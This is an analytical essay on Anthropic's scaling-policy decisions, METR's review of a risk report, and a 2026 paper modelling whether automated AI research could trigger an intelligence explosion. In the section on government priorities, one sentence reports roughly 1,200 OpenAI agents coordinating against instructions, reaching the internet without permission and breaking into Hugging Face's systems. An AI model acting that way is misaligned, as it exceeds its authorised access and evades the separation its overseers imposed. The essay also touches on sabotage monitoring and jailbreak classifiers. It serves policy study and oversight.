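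Anthropic made both decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of if-then commitments dating from September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline and ASL-3 for more dangerous models. Anthropic left higher levels largely undefined until it knew more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force when Opus 4 was released, describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

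### Safeguards without proof

The weapons threshold concerned models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the announcement of the May 2025 decision, explains that the policy required ASL-3 for any model that had reached the threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so it applied the stricter standard.

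The tests suggested danger but didn't prove it. In one trial, Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic considered this close enough to its level of concern that it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. But writing a better plan doesn't show that a novice could carry it out in a laboratory.

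Anthropic could act quickly because it had prepared. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company expected that later models might require the standard, so it began putting it in place when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't yet require it.

The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous content. Anthropic also ran more powerful classifiers afterwards to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer questions it should refuse. It worried most about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, and paid outsiders to look for them. It exempted some vetted users from the classifiers so that people with legitimate reasons to ask about pathogens could still do so. The standard also protected the model's files from theft.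 ASL-2 had covered opportunistic thieves, and ASL-3 was supposed to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

Anthropic narrowed this security standard eight days before it released Opus 4. The earlier text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers the company had to stop. According to the policy's change log, the May 2025 amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it. A rule that requires safeguards in cases of doubt protects people less if the company can redefine them.

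Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 alone and at "reasonable costs". Its researchers had reported in early 2025 that a prototype of the classifiers added about 24 percent to the computing needed to run a model and raised its refusal rate on ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. In the model set out earlier, if there is an even chance that proof would come too late, reducing the cost c from 5 to 1 lowers the bar for acting from 15 to about 3 percent. Anthropic could therefore justify the safeguards even if it thought Opus 4 was probably harmless.

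Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional", according to a commenter who quotes the phrase under *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an online post critical of the company. The commenter was confused about how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic only treats as if it had. There is no difference in daily use, but Anthropic could in principle remove provisional safeguards after showing that the model was below the threshold.

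By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity" and kept the safeguards. It also admitted that, because it was uncertain itself, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

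OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a web browser and other software. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a "High" threshold for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but as a precaution it classified the system as High and turned on the matching safeguards. It treated GPT-5 the same way in August.

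### The case for low risk

Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, under the old policy. The relevant threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February Anthropic announced that the model did not cross it, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective assessments than it would have liked.

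Doubt about the threshold still had a consequence at this point, though a minor one. If a model crossed AI R&D-4, the policy required Anthropic to write a report on the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced them. When it released the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write such a report for every clearly stronger frontier model, so that it wouldn't have to rely only on its judgement about the threshold. It published the report on Opus 4.6 the same day.

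Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version and published its first report under it, the *Risk Report* (2026). The new threshold for automated research covered AI that could do all the work of the best large research teams, or dramatically speed it up, in fields such as weapons, energy and AI. Anthropic considered this the most serious of its four priority risks. Rapid progress could give one government a decisive military lead, and AI systems with dangerous goals could use new technology against people. Automated AI research could also bring on many other risks very quickly.

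Anthropic's argument that the risk was nevertheless very low had four steps:

1. Automated research could have effects on this scale once AI can do nearly everything that researchers do.
2. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early indicator for other fields.
3. Opus 4.6 could not yet replace even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it was far from replacing all of them.
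4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low, and would be even if every AI developer had similar models and practices.

Most of the evidence concerned the comparison with an entry-level researcher.

| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems from SWE-bench Verified | Solved 21.24 on average |
| Internal suite 1: improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
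| Internal suite 2: scaled-down versions of Anthropic's own research projects | 0.613, where a score below 0.6 would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None believed the model met the threshold, according to Anthropic |
| Trend in model improvement | Fairly steady over the past year, with low confidence |

The two internal suites could no longer show that Opus 4.6 was less capable than a junior researcher, though they didn't establish that it was as capable. The model had no room left to improve on most of the tasks in suite 1, and its score of 0.613 on suite 2 was just above a threshold that the suite's designer had chosen by judgement. It still failed more than half of the software problems, but fixing bugs is only part of research. Anthropic thought the model might be approaching the level of entry-level staff on well-defined tasks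 with clear criteria for success.

The argument therefore rested mostly on the survey. Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50 percent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. The staff said that the model couldn't manage a week-long, ambiguous task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. They also thought it lacked taste and had trouble revising its plans in response to new information. They estimated that it raised their own productivity by between 30 and 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or a doubling of output.

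To check whether progress was speeding up, Anthropic asked how much more computing power the previous model would have needed to match the new one. An increase in that amount from one generation to the next would suggest acceleration. The company saw no clear sign of this, but described the work as early-stage.

### METR's review

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, began its review in March 2026 with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, released in May, METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but judges the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR rated each of its objections as minor, significant or critical. It would have rejected the conclusion if it had found a critical objection, but it found none.

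METR rated the small sample as a minor problem. If one in ten of Anthropic's technical staff thought the model could replace a junior researcher, a random sample of 16 would contain none of them about 19 percent of the time. METR rated the answer options as a significant problem, which more responses would not have fixed. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered everything from zero to 45 percent and beyond, so the result would have been unanimous even if all 16 people had put the chance at 45 percent. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting people write in any number.

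The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The title mentioned ASL-4, and the opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" that level. The key question appeared in a table of abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this might lead people to understate the model's abilities, though it rated the problem as minor.

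Five of the 16 had first given an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations, and it noted that people may give safer-sounding answers in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic didn't ask the employees who first answered "unlikely" whether they had misread the question, so the follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction.

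METR doubted self-reports because of its own randomised trial in 2025, in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19 percent. If Anthropic's staff made similar errors, they would overrate the model, which would make their answer of "unlikely" more convincing. But the survey also asked people to predict how much better the model could become with three months of work on its tools. METR was especially sceptical of such predictions from people who hadn't used the model for long, which could be wrong in either direction. It rated poor calibration as significant.

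The most important objection, which doesn't depend on the survey, is that AI might speed up researchers' work enough to be dangerous even if it can't replace them. METR's example is a company where AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the direction. If engineering, experiments and analysis take up 80 percent of research time and AI makes them almost instantaneous, research could go up to five times as fast, even though every employee could truthfully say that the model couldn't replace a colleague.

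Anthropic's threshold included dramatic acceleration, but its argument was almost entirely about replacement. The main evidence on acceleration was the trend in model improvement, in which Anthropic had little confidence. The reported doubling of productivity doesn't show whether AI progress accelerated dramatically, because progress also depends on computing power and may have sped up by much less. METR recommended tracking earlier signs, such as the efficiency of training methods and spending on different parts of research.

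METR also wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early indicator for other fields. It thought the assumption was probably right, but a test of AI research would give no warning if AI could automate some dangerous part of biology first.

Anthropic had privately given METR further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which made the risk look lower. METR still needed outside evidence to agree that the risk was very low. This came from its own tests of Opus 4.6 and from months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion.

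The months of public use came after Anthropic's decision, so they show that its conclusion was probably right but not that it had good enough grounds at the time. A company can't use this kind of evidence to decide whether to release its next model or let its own researchers use it. METR's review also came late, because by the time it was finished Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

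Anthropic's response concerned one error of fact. It told METR that one of the five employees it had contacted had never directly answered the key question, and had been "clearly answering something different". METR objected that the report had counted this missing answer as a "no", when fifteen people had put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-ups and one hadn't answered. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, and published one review of the original report and another that assumed the correction. It kept its objections to the answer options, the calibration and the missing case of partial automation in both. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it allowed both reviews to appear without redactions.

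### How the threshold changed

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in regulating AI safety, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards planned for the higher levels. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

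Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, also argues that if one company pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the terms of the earlier model, Anthropic thinks e is small when it acts alone and c is large. This is a reasonable argument against an unconditional promise to pause, but it also lets each company cite the others as a reason not to act.

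The definition of dangerous research automation changed several times as well.

| Policy | What counted as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| March 2025 (version 2.1) | Two separate levels: automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| February 2026 (version 3.0) | Fully automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams, with two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year as a measure of acceleration |
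| April 2026 (version 3.1) | As before, but doubling now clearly refers to AI capabilities overall, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 (version 3.4) | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to automation |

Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold just as it was finding it hard to rule out that the threshold had been crossed. One argument for dropping it is that replacing junior researchers may not be dangerous in itself. But a lower threshold can give warning before a higher one is reached, and Anthropic concedes in its July policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

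A doubling of the pace means as much progress in one year as would normally take two. If models usually become 9 times more capable a year, measured by the computing power needed to match them, a doubled pace would make them 81 times more capable in a year. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would have expected without much help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

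### What doubt now triggers

The July policy treats the threshold as met "if we determine" that either condition holds. If Anthropic can't tell, the threshold isn't met, so failing to rule it out no longer triggers anything specific to automated research. In May 2025, doubt about the weapons threshold was enough to require ASL-3. Because the tests are often inconclusive, this change in wording could matter more than any improvement in the tests.

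Other parts of the policy still call for precautions when the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against weapons. A model meets the threshold for sabotage by AI systems if sabotage is merely "plausible", and the industry recommendations then ask the developer for a strong argument that it won't happen. In the February report, Anthropic judged that some of its models met this threshold and made that argument. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

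For automated research, the word "expect" partly makes up for the change. Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a doubling to show up in finished models, and it only has to find it plausible that automation is responsible. If it takes forecasts seriously, it could therefore act earlier than under a rule that required measured acceleration. But Anthropic makes the forecast itself, and its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy have the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

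Crossing the threshold leads mainly to better security and closer monitoring. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' goals and better internal searches for jailbreaks. Several of these plans were already public goals in February, when Anthropic judged that no model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic must get an outside review if a risk report covers a model over the threshold and leaves out information readers would need to judge the conclusion.

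The industry recommendations go much further. Under them, a developer should show that even employees with full access, including the chief executive, couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that teams backed by the most powerful states couldn't steal the models and do the same. Anthropic commits to this kind of standard only in certain situations. If it has or is about to have a model over the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It makes a similar commitment for cases where it is confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations. Otherwise, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

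*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy posted online, predicts that some people will be upset by the move away from hard commitments. It replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This is a fair answer to anyone who thought the old promises were unbreakable. However, having to withdraw a promise in public does a company some harm, which it avoids if it promised only to consider a pause.

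Anthropic used the forecasting clause within months. In November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

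With this decision, Anthropic acted before it had proof. It had given a good reason for doing so a week earlier, when it told investors that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But outsiders can't check the new determination, because Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

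In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was still "evaluating the implications". Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The April revision of its policy had made clear that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even when no rule required it. The July version was still in force when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

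## The September 2026 paper on whether automated research would speed itself up

When Anthropic determined in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, it relied on what it expected from future models. Such a forecast depends on how the pace of research changes as AI takes over more of the work. Automation might raise the pace once, by a fixed multiple, or each improvement might bring the next one sooner. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and conclude that the second outcome is possible. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but still ask governments to start preparing urgently.

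The paper came out on 28 September and drew attention partly because of who wrote it. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that the authors include the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-founder of Anthropic. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto are also authors. Some of these people can see evidence that outsiders can't, but they also work for companies that benefit when the public thinks their products are powerful. The argument relies mostly on published data, so readers don't have to take it on trust. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports that AI researchers remain divided on whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all.

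### How research could feed on itself

Better AI systems enlarge the research workforce because they can do more of the work and do it faster. The larger workforce then builds still better AI systems, which enlarge it again. This kind of feedback isn't new, since engineers already use better chips to run better chip-design software. But in AI research, AI might do a growing share of the work, and eventually all of it.

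Chan and colleagues consider only software, meaning algorithms, code, training data and research methods. A company can start using an improved model almost immediately, but better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

The paper estimates how many AI researchers OpenAI could run at once. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, tokens being the word fragments that language models read and write. On one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. This assumes that a model as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models, and that OpenAI would use none of its computing power to serve customers.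 If such a model cost a hundred times as much to run, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000, still far more than the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ.

### The returns to research effort

A bigger workforce finds more improvements, but improvements get harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, measure the balance between these effects. Roughly, r is the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles.

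Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling of the total research done so far requires twice as much new work as the doubling before. If r is above 1, the workforce more than doubles each time, so the next doubling takes less time and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, the workforce doubles and the pace stays steady. If r is below 1, the workforce less than doubles, so progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last.

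The supplementary material puts this into an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is software quality and E is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour adds, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This growth rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

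The estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared how fast the number of people publishing papers in a field grew with how fast training became more efficient. Their central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with computer vision near the bottom and language models at the top. The 90 percent intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and two of the three include values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions in this debate as "shakier than most people realize".

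### A tenfold pace in 17 months

Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39 and r is about 1.39. Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. For the first doubling, Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to halve the computing power needed for training. Successive doublings then take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 months.

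Reaching a tenfold growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings, which the paper rounds up to nine. Those nine doublings would take about 17 months in total. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The result depends heavily on r. The table shows the result for other values of r, with β kept at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Pace has doubled after | Pace is tenfold after |
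|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115% | never (it halves after 30 months) | never |
| 1.0 | 100% | never | never |
| 1.07 | 95% | 47 months | 85 months |
| 1.2 | 87% | 17 months | 31 months |
| 1.39 | 76% | 9.5 months | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 53% | 5 months | 9 months |

The times in this table are measured from when AI research is fully automated, not from today. The tenfold figure also applies only to software. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, an earlier simulation by the research organisation Forethought, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more computing power. If that's right and computing power stops growing, a tenfold speedup in software progress would make overall AI progress about five times as fast as it has been.

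The value of 1.40 for λ is also odd. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A value above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles what they achieve. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months instead of 17. This modest change shows that the ratio alone doesn't determine the speed.

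If the doubling times kept shrinking in the same way, infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months, which nobody expects to happen. The equation must fail at some point, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. To reach the tenfold pace, r has to hold up while software becomes nearly 400 times as efficient, and nobody knows whether software can improve that much.

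### Are the returns really above 1?

Diminishing returns are the first of five frictions that might prevent an explosion, and r is meant to measure them. The estimates of r may be too high because they come from years in which companies were also using much more computing power, and some software improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much bigger gains in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the progress credited to better software may therefore have come from using more chips.

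Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses as an input a study that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only a factor of about 2.6 didn't depend on scale. If only that part counted, r would be around 0.1, far below 1.39. This is surely too pessimistic, since new methods could still bring large gains at the scale companies have already reached.

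Other omissions have the opposite effect. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, including better tools for the model to use. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of worse ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one. If so, improvements in ability would add more to the workforce than the equation accounts for.

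The estimates also measure how efficiently companies can train a model, while the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on the cost of running one. Tadepalli, who like Chan works at GovAI, mainly uses running costs. He finds that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale and research staff by 0.86, so his r is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. With an r of 1.07, 17 months becomes seven years in the table above.

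### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. If millions of AI researchers share the chips that a few thousand people used before, most of them may spend their time waiting. How much this matters depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, computing power eventually limits research however much labour there is.

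Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024. They got opposite answers from two models of the same data.

In the paper's first model, research depends on the total computing power available. The price of computing power fell steeply compared with wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so labour could replace chips quite easily. In the second model, research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the share of spending that went to wages fell. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is effectively zero, so more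 researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

The data are too limited to show which model is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They say their robustness checks gave qualitatively similar results. But when they calculated computing prices differently, the estimate from the first model fell from above 1 to 0.89, although the margin of error includes 1.

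Chan and colleagues treat computing power as an open question. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models. But researchers can already predict some results from very small tests, and more research might improve these predictions.

Even an elasticity below 1 may leave room for a large acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which the elasticity is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold, to a year's progress every twelve days, before the shortage of chips stopped further gains. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and computing power, the same formula would allow only a twofold gain.

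In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider possible shortages of computing power for running AI researchers and training new models, as well as for experiments. A company has to divide its chips among these uses, so running more AI researchers may leave fewer chips for testing their ideas.

### Data and tasks that resist automation

Language models learned mostly from text on the internet, and the supply of that text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for a model that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, companies now address these limits by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. This method suits AI research fairly well because a program can often check quickly whether a change made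 training faster. In biology, checking a result may take months of laboratory work. A shortage of training data could therefore slow AI's progress in other sciences without slowing AI research much.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate, and by Amdahl's law they would limit the overall speed. Davidson, who is also an author of the September paper, showed with colleagues that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle overcome this limit. But their result comes from a model, and there is little data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

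Tadepalli tries to fill the gap by setting two conditions for an explosion. AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and it must become cheaper to run quickly enough. If only the first holds, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks. If only the second holds, the work that people still do limits what the cheap AI labour can achieve.

To test the first condition, he combines METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. He estimates that each doubling of the length AI can complete automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before, more than three times as fast as the condition requires. The second condition is barely met, with an r of 1.07.

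Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and 49 percent of the runs produced an explosion. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. The model also never reaches full automation. His more robust result is that running costs were the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the runs, so the tasks people still do may not be the main obstacle.

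### Slow training runs

Training a leading model can take three months or more, but the last doubling in the 17-month calculation takes about two weeks. If every improvement required a new three-month training run, each new model would have to be about 64 times as efficient as the one before to keep that pace.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines the generation time as the time it takes to go round the loop once. He proves that, however much each generation improves on the last, progress can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the generation time has a minimum, however short, only finitely many generations fit into a year, and each adds only a finite amount. The equation in the September paper doesn't show this limit because it treats improvement as continuous.

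Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are short, as when a model rewrites the software around it in seconds, but he expects the gains from these to run out if the model itself doesn't change. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up while automation shortens the generation time, then continue at a steady but much faster rate, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit.

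Companies may be able to get around slow training by continuing to improve the same model after its initial training and by using more efficient methods to shorten training runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have historically made both training runs and experiments more efficient. Nobody has direct evidence of how far such improvements can go.

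Ord's result rules out the most extreme curves, but he doesn't think it makes automated research safe. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### What would change the estimate

Each friction suggests something to measure.

| Measurement | Acceleration is more likely if | Acceleration is less likely if |
|---|---|---|
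| Cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance | It falls faster than research labour grows | It falls more slowly |
| Small experiments | They predict what works in the largest models | Experiments have to grow with the models |
| Fields where answers are hard to check | AI keeps improving with data it generates itself | Progress stalls |
| Research tasks that only people can do | They keep shrinking | A few essential ones remain |
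| Time between generations of models | It keeps falling | It levels off at weeks or months |

The first row probably deserves the most effort. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. No run in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of runs in the fastest fifth did. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, which would cover the last row.

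These measurements could change the estimate a lot, but they couldn't settle it. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion unless we assume a particular form for the growth curve, because returns can improve or worsen later. An r of 1.3 this year is evidence of acceleration, but that value may not hold over the next eight doublings.

Detecting the start of an acceleration is a separate problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published by Chan and colleagues in March 2026, proposes 14 indicators for tracking automation and its effects. One is the share of computing power that a company uses to run AI for its own staff. If this rises relative to the share that serves customers, AI is probably doing more of the research. Two others are how often AI shapes major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run, and how many defects turn up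 in AI-generated work. A rise in both would be more worrying than a rise in either alone. The indicators also include attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide their actions.

Some indicators could mislead. The number of researchers might not fall as research is automated, because people become more valuable while they are still the bottleneck. A company could therefore keep hiring until shortly before it needed nobody. Progress might also stay slow while AI does almost everything except set the direction of research. Automating that last task would hardly change the indicators but could greatly speed up the work. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, and they might understate automation to avoid regulation.

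*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also warns that many of its indicators lag behind events, so there may already be less time to act when they look alarming. It doesn't say what level would be too high. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises it for this, and notes that Anthropic publishes some figures but hasn't proposed levels at which those figures would trigger limits on automation.

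### How long the window might be

Suppose a government responds only once the pace of software progress has doubled, and wants its measures to work before the pace is tenfold. It has about seven and a half months if r is 1.39, 14 months if r is 1.2, and four months if r is 1.9. It would spend some of this time confirming that the doubling was real. If it then needs a year to pass a law, the chance of being too late, called h earlier, is close to 1 when r is 1.39 or 1.9.

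The frictions and a slow approach to full automation could each make the window much longer. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from METR's measurements and tentatively expect AI to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. They think productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it, so there may be a year or more of warning before the period in the table begins. The calculation also assumes that AI systems would cooperate in improving their successors, which some critics doubt.

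A tenfold pace isn't a catastrophe in itself, and defences may speed up too. In computer security, AI can find weaknesses and help repair them at similar speeds. Defence is harder in biology because a virus spreads by itself. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people would still have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. The window may be shortest where defence depends on factories, clinics and laws.

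### What the paper asks governments to do

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, because normal policymaking would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. They set three priorities.

The first is to see what is happening inside the companies. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI systems that companies use for their own research or don't specify what to report. The paper suggests standard reports to governments and auditors, and independent tests before a company uses a new model internally. Auditors might also work inside some companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. The auditors would need to know how each company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running automated researchers to estimate r properly.

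The second priority is developing ways to steer and constrain an explosion. Governments could require adequate safety measures before research continues, or limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. They could also prepare to pause particular research jobs in data centres and develop methods for checking whether companies and countries keep to an agreement. The paper recommends isolated computer networks for some tests. In a recent incident that supports this recommendation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

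Tadepalli's results suggest a more specific target for a government that wants to prevent an explosion. If running costs are the bottleneck, it could try to slow improvements in efficiency. At his central estimate, reducing the returns by about 6 percent would be enough. But his interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the necessary reduction could be anywhere from zero to more than half.

The third priority is to prepare society for the effects. This includes emergency plans, defences against biological attacks, and safe ways for governments to use AI to respond faster. The paper also recommends legal limits on how governments use AI, and access to capable systems for citizens who want to detect and contest abuses.

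Most of this is preparation, and an r that might be 0.8 or 1.9 is reason enough to draft emergency plans and collect better data. It is a much weaker reason to limit research now, and Chan and colleagues don't recommend that. Deciding when to activate emergency measures is harder. They don't say which evidence should trigger which measure, and they leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work. Unless governments agree on triggers beforehand, they will have to argue about the evidence when they have the least time.

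The paper also warns that governments could abuse these powers. A badly designed mechanism could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Published triggers that apply equally to all companies would make this harder. But governments may receive much of the relevant evidence in confidence. If an official orders one company to stop and lets its rival continue, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the evidence justified the difference.

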